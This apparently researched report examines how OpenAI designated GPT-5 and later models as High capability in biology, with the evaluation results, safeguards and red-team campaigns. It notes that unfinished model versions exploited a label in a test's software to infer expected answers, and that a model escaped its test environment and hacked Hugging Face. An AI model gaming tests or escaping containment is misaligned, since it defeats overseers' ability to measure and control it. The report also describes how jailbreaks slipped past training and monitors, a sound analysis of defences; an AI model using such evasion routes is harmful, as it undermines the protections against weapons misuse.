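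However, gpt-5-main did better on factual recall than gpt-5-thinking-mini, which OpenAI did monitor. When OpenAI ran SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, without web access, gpt-5-main answered 46% of questions correctly, compared with 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 55% for gpt-5-thinking. SimpleQA is not a biology test, but a novice needs facts as well as reasoning.

The fast model, gpt-5-main, was also easier to manipulate. When OpenAI combined known jailbreaks with requests about nonviolent crime and other illicit activity, gpt-5-main gave unsafe answers 6.6% of the time, compared with 0.5% for gpt-5-thinking. Although this was not a biology test, it suggests that gpt-5-main, which had no biology monitors, needed a second layer of protection more than gpt-5-thinking did.

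An unmonitored model also limits how much risk safeguards on a stronger model can prevent. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 novices would succeed with 2021 tools, 3 with gpt-5-main and 5 with gpt-5-thinking. Even if the safeguards on gpt-5-thinking worked perfectly, novices could switch to gpt-5-main and 3 in 1,000 would still succeed, so the safeguards would prevent only half of the added risk. They could prevent all of it only if gpt-5-main were no more useful than the 2021 tools.

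People can also combine models, for example by using the fast model for background and the reasoning model for the hard parts. OpenAI's novice study used ChatGPT agent, so it did not test what people could do by switching between GPT-5 models.

Whether the split was justified therefore depends on how capable gpt-5-main was in biology, and outsiders could not judge that from the system card. OpenAI did not publish a conclusion about it, and its three red-teaming campaigns on biological weapons tested gpt-5-thinking, two of them in comparison with o3.

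### The designation reaches faster and cheaper models

| Date | Models treated as High in biology | How OpenAI described the decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | gpt-5-thinking | Precautionary, without definitive evidence |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Continuing the approach it took with GPT-5.2 Thinking |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | The first Instant model treated as High |
| June 2026 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Test results met the High threshold |
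| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | All three treated as High |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna | All three treated as High, Astra as a precaution |

OpenAI also treated the main GPT-5.5 model as High. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applied the designation to an entire new family for the first time in this series: the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra, and Luna, the fastest and least expensive. OpenAI adapted each model's safeguards to its capabilities, so the three did not have identical protections.

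By 2026, the argument for leaving small models out of the designation had become much weaker. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the small GPT-6 Luna scored 49.1% on the virology troubleshooting test, well above the 31% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. A year earlier, SecureBio had measured gpt-5-thinking at 41.4%. The two versions of the test may have differed somewhat, but OpenAI's cheapest new model was probably at least as good at these questions as its 2025 flagship.

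### Did OpenAI ever say that a model had crossed the threshold?

OpenAI's wording became firmer in early 2026 and then more cautious again. In the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI again said it was treating the launch as High, but left out the earlier sentence about having no definitive evidence. Without that sentence, the designation sounded more settled, but it was still not a finding that the model had crossed the threshold.

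The firmest statement came in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026). Rosalind is a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training in the life sciences, available only to approved organizations. OpenAI wrote that the biology and chemistry evaluations "met our threshold for High capability."

Three months later, OpenAI said in its overall summary that it had determined that the more general GPT-6 Astra reached the High level in biology. But in the detailed biology section, it concluded that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High" and added that laboratory studies of uplift might change this conclusion. The biology section is more informative because it explains the evidence.

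That evidence came mainly from four written tests. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each, based on how well experts do. Because Astra refused many questions, OpenAI also calculated an adjusted score, counting every refusal as correct.

| Test | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, adjusted for refusals | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
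| ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | 44.4% | 34.9% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | 45.3% | 38.6% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, but only two without the adjustment. On the tacit knowledge test, the adjustment added 16 correct answers out of 60. Astra would probably have gotten some of those questions wrong, so its adjusted score of 90% is likely too high. But overestimating the score is sensible when the purpose is to rule out danger. The adjustment also partly addresses the complaint that OpenAI relied on lower bounds, although it corrects only for refusals, not for other ways testers might fail to bring out a model's full ability.

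By the same thresholds, gpt-5-thinking would have passed at most two tests in 2025: virology and possibly TroubleshootingBench. The evidence for High was therefore stronger by September 2026, but not decisive. Astra's unadjusted ProtocolQA score was still slightly below the median expert's 42%. OpenAI was also considering retiring two of the tests that Astra passed, because they may have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between strong models.

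This probably explains the statement about Rosalind too. OpenAI uses "threshold" for both the scores it chose for its tests and High capability itself, so "met our threshold" can sound like a stronger finding than the evidence supports.

### Has any model come close to Critical in biology?

The Critical finding that OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* concerned only cybersecurity. Two days later, OpenAI reported in the system card that Astra was below the Critical threshold on all four biology tests the company now uses for that level. In each test, the model has to predict the results of real experiments, most of them unpublished.

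| What the model predicts | Critical threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How well modified gene-therapy viruses assemble | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.534 |
| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.273 |
| How well viruses enter different animals' cells | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.463 |
| How a virus of bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 9.40 | 11.35 | 12.58 | 12.9 |

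The models came closest to the threshold on the gene-therapy test. A simple method based on a freely available protein model scores 0.288, and Astra covered about three-quarters of the distance from that baseline to the threshold. But Astra did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it did worse than Sol at predicting viral evolution. These results don't suggest that the models are rapidly approaching Critical.

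How much reassurance they offer depends on the thresholds, which are provisional. OpenAI called three of them difficult to set and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It had also been revising the thresholds on two older tests. For Rosalind in June, it used 50% for a protein-binding test and 80% for a DNA-design test, but by September it gave the earlier thresholds as 30% and 90%. It then retired both tests, in part because some unfinished versions of the model had used a label left in the protein test's software to work out how many correct answers to expect.

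The four new tests also cover only part of the Critical definition. Predicting experimental results is relevant to designing a new threat, but it is weak evidence of whether a model could make one in a laboratory without human help. SecureBio's separate tests, which OpenAI summarized in the card, showed clearer progress in models' ability to work independently. When asked to rebuild biological AI models from published papers, a version of Astra without biological safeguards reached 83% of the original models' performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

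OpenAI began to examine laboratory work more directly with GPT-6.2, released on November 17. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes an exploratory test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own. OpenAI kept both GPT-6.2 models at High in biology, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is consistent with that rating, since it found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological capability.

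## What safeguards did the designation bring?

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking to withhold dangerous details, added two automated checks, reviewed and banned suspicious accounts, and set up a process for fixing flaws. It also relied on security controls to prevent theft of the models. o3 already had early versions of several of these safeguards, so the designation mainly brought stronger versions and a formal argument that they were sufficient.

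OpenAI measured how often the training and the automated checks worked on difficult cases. It published much less about the bans, the repairs and the security controls, even though its case for release depended on them.

### The attack OpenAI planned for

OpenAI designed the safeguards around a threat model, which is an account of who might misuse a system, what steps they would take and where the system could help them. OpenAI developed it with specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology. It covers two routes to severe harm:

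- A novice acquires or creates a known biological threat and deploys it. This is the route that the High threshold describes.
- An expert gets direct help with creating, modifying and deploying a known threat. OpenAI added this route on the advice of outside specialists.

To find out where safeguards would matter most, OpenAI mapped how an attacker might obtain or modify a known respiratory virus and collected dozens of techniques that attackers might use. It called a step "critical" if failing at it would make an attacker give up or lose a lot of time, several kinds of attacker would face it, and AI could play a central part in completing it.

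OpenAI designed its safeguards around the assumption that an attacker would have to question the model for weeks or months. It was therefore most concerned about universal jailbreaks, and it expected to have time to notice a suspicious account. It also considered attackers who use several accounts, take over someone else's account or come back after a ban.

OpenAI acknowledged that its analysis was sensitive to assumptions about attackers' motives, resources and effort, and said it would revisit those assumptions as conditions changed. It planned to watch developments such as the growth of cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers.

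### Three classes of biological content

OpenAI sorted biological content into classes, which it used both to train the models and to build the automated checks. These are the three most important:

| Class | What it covers | What ordinary users get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaponization | Help that is typical of real weapons programs and unlikely to have a legitimate use, such as evading the safety checks on DNA orders | A refusal |
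| High-risk dual use | Help that meaningfully advances the design, modification, growth, stabilization or deployment of a self-replicating biological agent | No detailed, actionable help |
| Low-risk dual use | General explanations that would not directly enable someone to do laboratory work, design an agent on a computer or obtain materials | An answer |

Explaining how vaccines work would be low risk, but detailed help with growing a virus would be high risk, even if the person asking wanted to develop a vaccine. The risk class depends on what the answer would enable, because OpenAI usually can't verify why someone is asking. Legitimate researchers therefore lose some help, and OpenAI planned a separate access program for them.

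The published definition of high-risk dual use covers only self-replicating biological agents, so it excludes toxins and chemical weapons, even though the High designation covers chemistry as well as biology. OpenAI's general rules against helping with weapons still apply to them, but the company did not describe a similar set of classes for chemical knowledge. The first automated check also looks specifically for biology, so a purely chemical question might never reach the second check.

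### Training the models to answer safely

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to respond to each class in this way. It trained gpt-5-thinking to follow the same rules and added safe-completions, a training method that rewards a model for being as helpful as possible without giving an unsafe answer.

OpenAI had previously trained its models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to want. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes why this can fail. In its example, o3 fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about igniting fireworks material from a distance, but refused a version that asked for the same information and sounded more suspicious. This is a particular problem in biology, where most high-risk questions could come from either a researcher or an attacker.

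With safe-completions, the model first learns three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational details, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests safer alternatives. It then practices on many prompts, and each of its answers gets a helpfulness score and a safety score between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The scores below are hypothetical.

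| Response to a risky question | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation with safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Explanation with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

A seriously unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. But extra helpfulness can outweigh a mild violation, as in the last row, which is a possible weakness of the formula. How often this happens depends on how strictly the graders score borderline answers.

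Yuan and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, tested the method on 620 prompts related to biological risk. They found that gpt-5-thinking was safer and more helpful than o3. Its unsafe answers were also less severe. An AI model rated 14.7% of them as posing a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of safe-completions, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways. Yuan and colleagues therefore also compared two models that differed only in their safety training. On the biology prompts, the model with safe-completions was about as safe as the one trained to refuse, but scored about half a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale. When it failed, its answers tended to be less harmful. Safe-completions probably made GPT-5 more helpful and its failures less harmful, but GPT-5's lower failure rate in biology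 may have had other causes.

OpenAI tested the safety training on two sets of difficult biology prompts. People with biosafety-relevant PhDs wrote the first set while trying to get dangerous information out of a model. The second set resembled the riskiest requests in ordinary traffic. The table gives the share of answers that were safe without help from the automated checks.

| Model | Experts' prompts | Prompts resembling real traffic |
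| --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 77.9% | 90.5% |
| o3 | 82.9% | 89.9% |
| ChatGPT agent | 87.9% | 96.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 92.1% | 95.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 93.6% | 96.8% |

On the experts' prompts, the share of unsafe answers fell from 17.1% for o3 to 7.9% for gpt-5-thinking. The improvement over ChatGPT agent is less certain because the experts wrote their prompts while attacking the agent, which may have made the test harder for it than for gpt-5-thinking. The agent also did slightly better on the other set of prompts.

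Even the best models gave unsafe answers to several percent of these prompts. The prompts are much harder than typical questions, so the failure rate in everyday use should be far lower. But a determined attacker would ask hard questions, so OpenAI added further safeguards.

### The two automated checks

A two-tier system monitors all conversations with ChatGPT agent, gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini. The first tier is a topical classifier, a fast model that detects whether the content is related to biology. If it is, a slower model called the reasoning monitor classifies the response and determines whether the user may see it.

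The system checks the user's messages, the model's use of outside tools and the final answer. Checking tool use is important because an agent could do something dangerous with a program without describing it in the answer.

OpenAI published two main measurements for each tier. Recall is the share of relevant content that the check catches, and precision is the share of flagged content that is relevant.

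| Check | What it looks for | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topical classifier | Any biology-related content | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Weaponization or high-risk dual-use content | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI set the classifier to catch at least 95% of biology content, accepting more false alarms. About a quarter of what it flags isn't biology, but those mistakes do little harm because the reasoning monitor then determines whether to block the content. Misses are more serious because the missed content never reaches the monitor.

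The two recall figures come from very different tests. OpenAI tested the classifier on a sample representing ordinary traffic, so its recall may be lower than 96% when an attacker disguises a biology question as something else. It tested the reasoning monitor on a deliberately difficult set, which included borderline cases and jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version, so the monitor would probably catch more than 83.8% of straightforward violations.

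The precision figures also depend on how common dangerous content is. Suppose 100 of every million biology conversations are dangerous, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would catch about 84 of the 100 dangerous conversations and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. OpenAI therefore can't treat a single flag as good evidence that someone is planning an attack.

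OpenAI reused the two monitoring models for GPT-5 without repeating these measurements. That was reasonable for ChatGPT, where the conversations were probably similar, but riskier for the API, where developers can add their own instructions and use the model in unfamiliar ways. However, outside testers did attack GPT-5 with a version of the monitors in place.

### How often would a dangerous answer get through?

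A dangerous answer reaches the user only if the safety training fails and the monitoring system misses it. To catch it, both tiers have to work, because the classifier must pass the content on before the reasoning monitor can block it. The chance of both working is 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80.4%, which leaves a 19.6% chance of a miss. ChatGPT agent gave unsafe answers to 12.1% of the experts' prompts, so the combined figure is:

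0.121 × 0.196 ≈ 0.024, or 2.4%

The same calculation for gpt-5-thinking gives about 1.5%. OpenAI did not publish a combined figure. These estimates are only illustrative, because the three rates come from different test sets and multiplying them assumes that the failures are independent.

The model and the monitor may well fail on the same prompts, since a question phrased as harmless research might fool both for the same reason. Even if all the tests had used the same prompts, these rates would be consistent with any combined failure rate from 0%, if the monitors caught every unsafe answer the agent gave, to 12.1%, if they missed them all. However, the system checks each exchange at several points, so it may have more than one chance to catch a problem.

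The calculation is more useful for showing how the layers support each other. If the agent received 1,000 of these prompts, it would give about 121 unsafe answers, of which the monitors would block 97 and miss 24. An attacker would therefore trigger about four blocks for every unsafe answer they received, and someone asking dangerous questions for weeks would probably leave an obvious record of blocked answers.

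An attacker with a universal jailbreak that works against both the model and the monitors could get one dangerous answer after another without being blocked. Average success rates on individual prompts are therefore a poor guide to the remaining risk.

### Reviewing accounts and repairing flaws

OpenAI also scans conversations for signs that a user is trying to create a biological threat. Automated systems identify suspicious accounts, and human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, help decide whether to ban them. OpenAI tries to stop banned users from returning under another account. In "extreme cases," it may notify the police, but neither system card gives criteria for these.

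OpenAI tested this process on two days of its red teamers' conversations. Every active red teamer entered the queue for human review, and staff banned their accounts. This is good evidence that OpenAI can catch people who attack the system constantly, but weaker evidence that it can catch someone who asks an occasional risky question or spreads their questions over several accounts. OpenAI didn't report how long it took to ban each person.

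A Wall Street Journal investigation later described how OpenAI had handled real users. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) dates it to July 25, 2026, and describes a surge in dangerous questions after OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, summarized the main findings:

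- Hundreds of users around the world asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons.
- ChatGPT gave some of them instructions that a high school student could follow. Biology and terrorism experts who reviewed the conversations judged some of the answers "deadly accurate."
- OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the Journal that it does so when it considers a danger credible.

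The bans are consistent with OpenAI's claim that it can detect misuse when a model gives a dangerous answer. But the earlier layers let some harmful information reach users. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that employees kept finding problematic responses after GPT-5's release.

It's harder to know how much this reveals about the safeguards for High models. Neither summary names the model that gave the answers, and gpt-5-main, which handled most ChatGPT questions, had no listed biology monitor. Poisons are also largely outside OpenAI's published definition of high-risk dual use. Accurate instructions for poisoning someone are dangerous, but they don't show that a user could have caused the mass harm the High safeguards are meant to prevent.

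The Decoder also reports that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in the fall of 2025. It is unclear which rating this was, since OpenAI still treated its later reasoning models as High in biology.

The law did not require OpenAI to report these users. Reporting everyone who asks an alarming question would probably give the police mostly names of people who had no intention of hurting anyone. But a ban only removes someone from OpenAI's products, and someone serious about an attack can move to another company's model. OpenAI's decisions about when to contact the police therefore matter a great deal, and outsiders have little information to judge them by.

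The final layer in ChatGPT is what OpenAI calls rapid remediation. A team looks for new jailbreaks in users' conversations, on social media and through a bounty program that pays researchers to report them. The team confirms that a jailbreak works and that the monitors missed it, then updates the monitors, the policy or the tests. If necessary, OpenAI can retrain the model. Remediation can quickly close a publicly known gap, but it can't take back information that someone has already obtained.

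### Extra measures for developers

To deal with requests that come through developers, OpenAI added four main measures when it offered GPT-5 in the API:

- **Identifiers for end users:** Developers can attach a code called a safety identifier to each customer's requests. OpenAI can then review or ban one customer without cutting off the whole developer.
- **Delayed or interrupted answers:** OpenAI can hold back an answer to a flagged user until the monitors have checked it, or stop the model partway through an answer.
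- **Identity checks:** OpenAI may ask developers for identity or payment information, and may restrict or block those who don't provide it.
- **Screening without storage:** Some business customers have agreements under which OpenAI does not keep the model's output. OpenAI still screens their output for dangerous biology and can act on what it finds.

The last measure protects customers' privacy, but it may make slow misuse harder to detect. If OpenAI doesn't keep the answers, reviewers presumably can't search several months of them for a pattern.

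OpenAI classifies requests by risk, according to *Safety checks*, its guide for developers. If a developer's requests repeatedly reach a high level of risk, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning by email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the developer loses access. OpenAI thinks an attack would take weeks or months, so a week's delay is short by comparison, and the company can withhold individual answers in the meantime.

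The identifiers are a weaker safeguard because OpenAI recommends them but doesn't require them. OpenAI said in the GPT-5 system card that it might revoke a developer's access if the developer declined to use them after repeated harmful requests. Without them, an attacker may be hard to distinguish from the developer's other customers. The identifiers also depend on developers using them honestly and preventing blocked customers from opening new accounts, which OpenAI asks them to do.

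OpenAI has since made more use of patterns in an account's behavior. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a check may delay an answer in ChatGPT, the API or Codex, its coding product, or prevent it from appearing at all. OpenAI says that many potentially risky requests in a short period can trigger temporary checks on everything an account asks GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, including questions unrelated to biology. Activity in Codex can also affect ChatGPT. This approach is better suited to stopping a persistent attacker than judging each answer separately, but a researcher who studies viruses every day may trigger the same checks.

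### Protecting the model from theft

None of these safeguards would help if someone stole the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and needs to run. A thief could run the model on their own computers, where OpenAI could not monitor conversations or ban anyone. Pearl notes that techniques exist for removing a model's refusals using its weights. A thief who stole a helpful-only version would not need them. OpenAI could not fix a theft with an update, as it can with a jailbreak.

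Each system card has only a short section on security. OpenAI wrote that it limits access to the weights, hardens its infrastructure, controls what data can leave its systems and monitors for theft. It also has teams that respond to intrusions, study outside threats and watch for risks from insiders. The wording is nearly the same as in the statement OpenAI published in June, before either model was released.

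The framework is much more specific about what a High model requires:

| Area | Examples of what OpenAI requires |
| --- | --- |
| Threat modeling | Regularly updated analysis of attacks from outside and inside the company |
| Layered defenses | Physical security, encryption and separated networks |
| Access | Only the access each employee needs, with strong authentication and regular reviews |
| Software and suppliers | Security reviews, and approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure |
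| Daily operations | Continuous monitoring, on-call staff at all hours and simulated attacks |
| Outside scrutiny | Independent audits, with key results summarized publicly |

OpenAI mostly describes good security practice. It does not specify which attackers its controls must withstand or how it would measure their success. The type of attacker matters because resisting a well-funded government is much harder than resisting a criminal group.

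OpenAI said it had activated the safeguards associated with High, but it didn't state in either system card that its controls met this standard. It also didn't name an auditor or summarize an audit. The controls may still have been strong. Publishing details about them could help a thief, but a statement that an independent auditor had confirmed compliance would have revealed very little.

The framework requires these controls while OpenAI is still developing a High model. OpenAI announced the designations at launch but did not say when the models had come under the High standard, so the timing is unclear.

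A later incident gives some reason for concern about OpenAI's security in general. The Decoder reported that in July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its restricted test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without detection. But this was a failure to contain a model rather than a theft of weights, and it happened a year after the two releases.

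### Was the remaining risk small enough?

OpenAI claimed that its safeguards as a whole would prevent users from causing severe harm by the routes in its threat model. It also claimed that if a dangerous answer did get through, it would detect the user and respond before severe harm occurred. Finally, it claimed that security controls would further reduce the risk of someone stealing a helpful-only version.

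The first claim is worded too strongly, because OpenAI admitted that someone might find a new universal jailbreak after launch and argued only that the risk was low enough. It also listed several smaller risks and its reasons for accepting them.

| Remaining risk | Why OpenAI considered it acceptable |
| --- | --- |
| Experts disagree about what to restrict, so the rules may allow some dangerous content | The rules err on the side of caution |
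| Users may collect dangerous information a little at a time | Novices in its quiz study did not gain significant uplift |
| Dangerous information may appear briefly in the agent's visible work, even if the system blocks the final answer | The information is unlikely to be detailed enough to use |
| Researchers with fewer restrictions may misuse the model or have poor security | OpenAI vets them and sets strict conditions |
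| In the API, OpenAI may not know whether a developer or a customer is responsible | Automated and human checks help tell them apart |

The third risk appears only in the agent's system card, and the fifth only in GPT-5's.

OpenAI's answer to the second risk is the weakest, because its hour-long quizzes reveal little about what someone could collect over several months. The design of the safeguards adds to the problem, because the reasoning monitor assesses responses individually and safe-completions encourage the model to give partial answers where it might once have refused. Answers that are each acceptable could be dangerous together. Only account review is likely to catch that, but OpenAI tested it with people who were openly attacking the system.

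The case is also incomplete for experts. In June, OpenAI wrote that it was training models to give "high-level insights that support expert understanding" while withholding the details a novice would need. This sensibly keeps the models useful to scientists, but it also leaves more help available to a malicious expert who can fill in the details. SecureBio raised a similar concern about GPT-5.5 in 2026. OpenAI had included experts in its threat model, but the study it cited on gradual leakage tested only novices.

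The assumption that an attack would take weeks or months may hold for the whole process, but an attacker might not need the model for all of it. By OpenAI's definition, failing at one critical step could stop an attack. Someone who could manage the other steps might need help with only that one, and could perhaps get it in a few conversations. The assumption is probably more reliable for novices, who need help with many steps, than for experts. More capable models could also shorten the time by giving better answers and making fewer mistakes.

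OpenAI argued that its rules were cautious, but The Decoder later reported that executives told staff the models shouldn't refuse too often, because that could get in the way of health researchers. This suggests that commercial or practical pressure could reduce the margin of safety over time, so OpenAI can't rely on its original caution indefinitely. The report doesn't prove that OpenAI relaxed its rules on biology, and unnecessary refusals do have real downsides.

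OpenAI could have made its case easier to judge by publishing more about how quickly it responds. In the framework, OpenAI suggests measuring how long it takes to fix a new jailbreak, how quickly human reviewers act, and how many accounts a red teamer can create without detection. It reported none of these figures for either release. The assumption about weeks or months leaves a large margin for error if reviewers typically ban a dangerous user within a day, but almost none if they take a month.

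## Could hired testers and bounty hunters break the safeguards?

Hired testers got past some of the safeguards on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, but by GPT-5's launch OpenAI had reported no case of a contractor getting high-quality dangerous answers past every layer. The UK AISI, which had more inside information, did find a jailbreak that evaded every layer. OpenAI offered rewards for universal jailbreaks after each release, but it has not announced whether anyone won.

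The testers included FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, and Gray Swan, a company that runs an online arena where people compete to break AI models.

| Test | Scale | Safeguards in place | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's hired experts | 16 people, hours not published | Safety training and early monitors | 179 submissions, 16 above OpenAI's risk threshold |
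| ChatGPT agent, FAR.AI | 40 hours over two weeks | Several layers, not itemized | Three partial vulnerabilities |
| GPT-5, comparison with o3 | Number of people not published | Safety training and a prototype monitor | gpt-5-thinking judged safer 60% of the time |
| GPT-5, hired experts using the API | 19 people, about 380 hours | Safety training and a prototype monitor | 46 reported jailbreaks, 3 with practically useful content |
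| GPT-5, Gray Swan | 28,367 attempts | Safety training, with the output monitor assessed separately | 277 successes |
| GPT-5, FAR.AI | 80 hours over one week | The API's safeguards | No high-quality answers past every layer |

### What testers got out of ChatGPT agent

OpenAI recruited 16 people from its network of outside red teamers to test ChatGPT agent. All had PhDs relevant to biosafety and had tested earlier reasoning models. They used a pre-release version of the ordinary web interface. Each tester chose a scoring rubric for the information an attacker would want and tried to get the highest score possible.

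The testers made 179 submissions. They considered 110 unsafe and the other 69 safe but worth a second look, including cases in which the agent seemed needlessly cautious. Sixteen of the 179 scored above OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk.

That is about 9% of the submissions, but it isn't the testers' success rate, because they chose what to submit. A tester who failed for days and submitted nothing would not affect the figure. OpenAI didn't publish how many conversations the testers had or how long they spent.

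OpenAI dealt with all 16 before launch. It may have changed the monitors or the product in some cases and decided that its rules allowed the content in others, but it didn't say how many fell into each group. A fix implies that the early safeguards had failed, while a decision to allow the content implies that they had worked as intended, even though the answer scored above a level that OpenAI considered risky. If OpenAI allowed many of the answers, either the rubrics gave too much credit for harmless information or the rules permitted too much.

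The three vulnerabilities FAR.AI found each overcame some of the agent's defenses but not all. FAR.AI concluded that the agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. But it warned that the safeguards depended heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, a "potential single point of failure." An attacker who got around this monitoring would have much less left to overcome. FAR.AI still preferred this approach to checking only the final answer, because the reasoning gives a monitor more evidence of what the model is trying to do.

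In forty hours, one person's working week, skilled testers can find what would take an amateur much longer. But OpenAI's threat model assumes that an attacker would keep going for weeks or months.

### Was GPT-5 harder to break than o3?

OpenAI tested GPT-5 in three campaigns on biological weapons, all with web browsing and a prototype of the monitoring system switched on. The first compared gpt-5-thinking with o3. OpenAI based it on a similar test about planning violent attacks, in which testers saw both models' answers side by side, without knowing which was which, and rated which was safer. The testers in the biology version had PhDs or were working toward one.

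They judged gpt-5-thinking safer 60.0% of the time, with a 95% interval from 53.2% to 66.9%. Two equally safe models would each win 50% of the time, so this is reasonable evidence of a modest improvement. In the test on violent attacks, gpt-5-thinking won 65.1% of the time. OpenAI attributed that result to the amount of detail in the answers and to safe-completions.

A win rate doesn't measure how dangerous either model is. Testers could prefer gpt-5-thinking because it gave slightly less detail in conversations where both models gave far too much. They could also prefer it when both answers were harmless.

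The second campaign partly filled this gap. Testers worked with one model at a time and tried to get the most complete answers they could on ten rubrics about biological weapons. GPT-5 and o3 had fairly similar scores, though o3 often disclosed slightly more. OpenAI had released o3 without having to show that its safeguards met the High standard, so GPT-5 being a little safer than o3 is weak evidence that GPT-5 met that standard.

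### Breaking the model without getting past the monitor

In the third campaign, 19 people with PhDs in biological fields tried to break gpt-5-thinking's safeguards through the API. About half had a lot of experience testing OpenAI's models this way. OpenAI chose the others for their background in computational biology, so they could try to use the model with biological design software. The whole group worked over a ten-day period and shared discoveries in a chat channel, which made the test more demanding than 19 separate attempts.

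They reported 46 potential jailbreaks in about 380 hours of work. Most of the reports included some prohibited content, but OpenAI thought only three contained information specific enough to be practically useful for developing a biological weapon.

OpenAI says its output monitor would have blocked those three. That wording is a little puzzling, because a prototype of the monitoring system was already running. OpenAI doesn't explain, but perhaps the prototype recorded problems without always blocking them, or a later version caught what it had missed.

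Gray Swan's participants tried to get answers to the same kind of rubric. They submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports in 28,367 attempts, a success rate of 0.98%. OpenAI grouped the reports into six jailbreaks and reviewed ten examples of each. It found that the output monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60. The other two had been wrongly graded as successes.

The 0.98% figure makes the model sound safer than it was. If each attempt had an independent 0.98% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, attempts aren't independent, because someone who finds a working method can reuse it. The six methods are therefore more informative than the success rate.

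However, the safeguards blocked Gray Swan's participants about once every four messages, so a persistent attacker would give OpenAI's reviewers many chances to notice their account.

The output monitor would have caught all three useful answers from the API campaign and all 58 real successes in the Gray Swan sample. It caught 83.8% of violations in OpenAI's own test, which was deliberately difficult.

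The monitor may not have been nearly perfect, for two reasons. First, 58 out of 58 is a small sample. If those examples were typical, the monitor could still have missed up to about 5% of the successes, or 14 of the 277. Second, OpenAI estimated what the monitor would have done, but real attackers might adapt after being blocked, as with its simulation for o3.

These results also suggest that FAR.AI's warning about ChatGPT agent applied to GPT-5. In the most serious cases, safety training had already failed, and OpenAI was relying on the monitor to block the answer.

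FAR.AI spent 80 hours attacking GPT-5's safeguards through the API. It found several partial vulnerabilities and one possible attack that got past the monitoring system but made the model's answers much worse. It also found a general-purpose jailbreak that bypassed some layers of the safeguards and could have extracted some information. OpenAI said using this jailbreak in practice would have triggered action against the account.

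FAR.AI thought the output monitor and some of the model's refusals had improved on earlier systems, but it also found brittle parts of the defenses. OpenAI released GPT-5 before it had finished dealing with the findings, saying it was fixing some of the vulnerabilities and would strengthen the system after launch. It wrote that any unaddressed vulnerabilities appeared in its discussion of remaining risks. But that discussion covers broad problems, such as disagreements over what to restrict, and doesn't identify any of them as a weakness FAR.AI found.

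Microsoft's AI red team tested gpt-5-thinking more broadly. Over several weeks, more than 70 of its security and safety experts, helped by automated tools, ran almost a million adversarial conversations. These covered 18 kinds of harm, including help for novices and experts with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Microsoft found the model highly resistant to simple, generic jailbreaks. Longer attacks tailored to the model sometimes worked, but they took a lot of effort and usually produced only moderately harmful content. OpenAI didn't publish separate figures for biology, so it's unclear how much of this testing bears on the High designation.

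### Testers got more access in 2026

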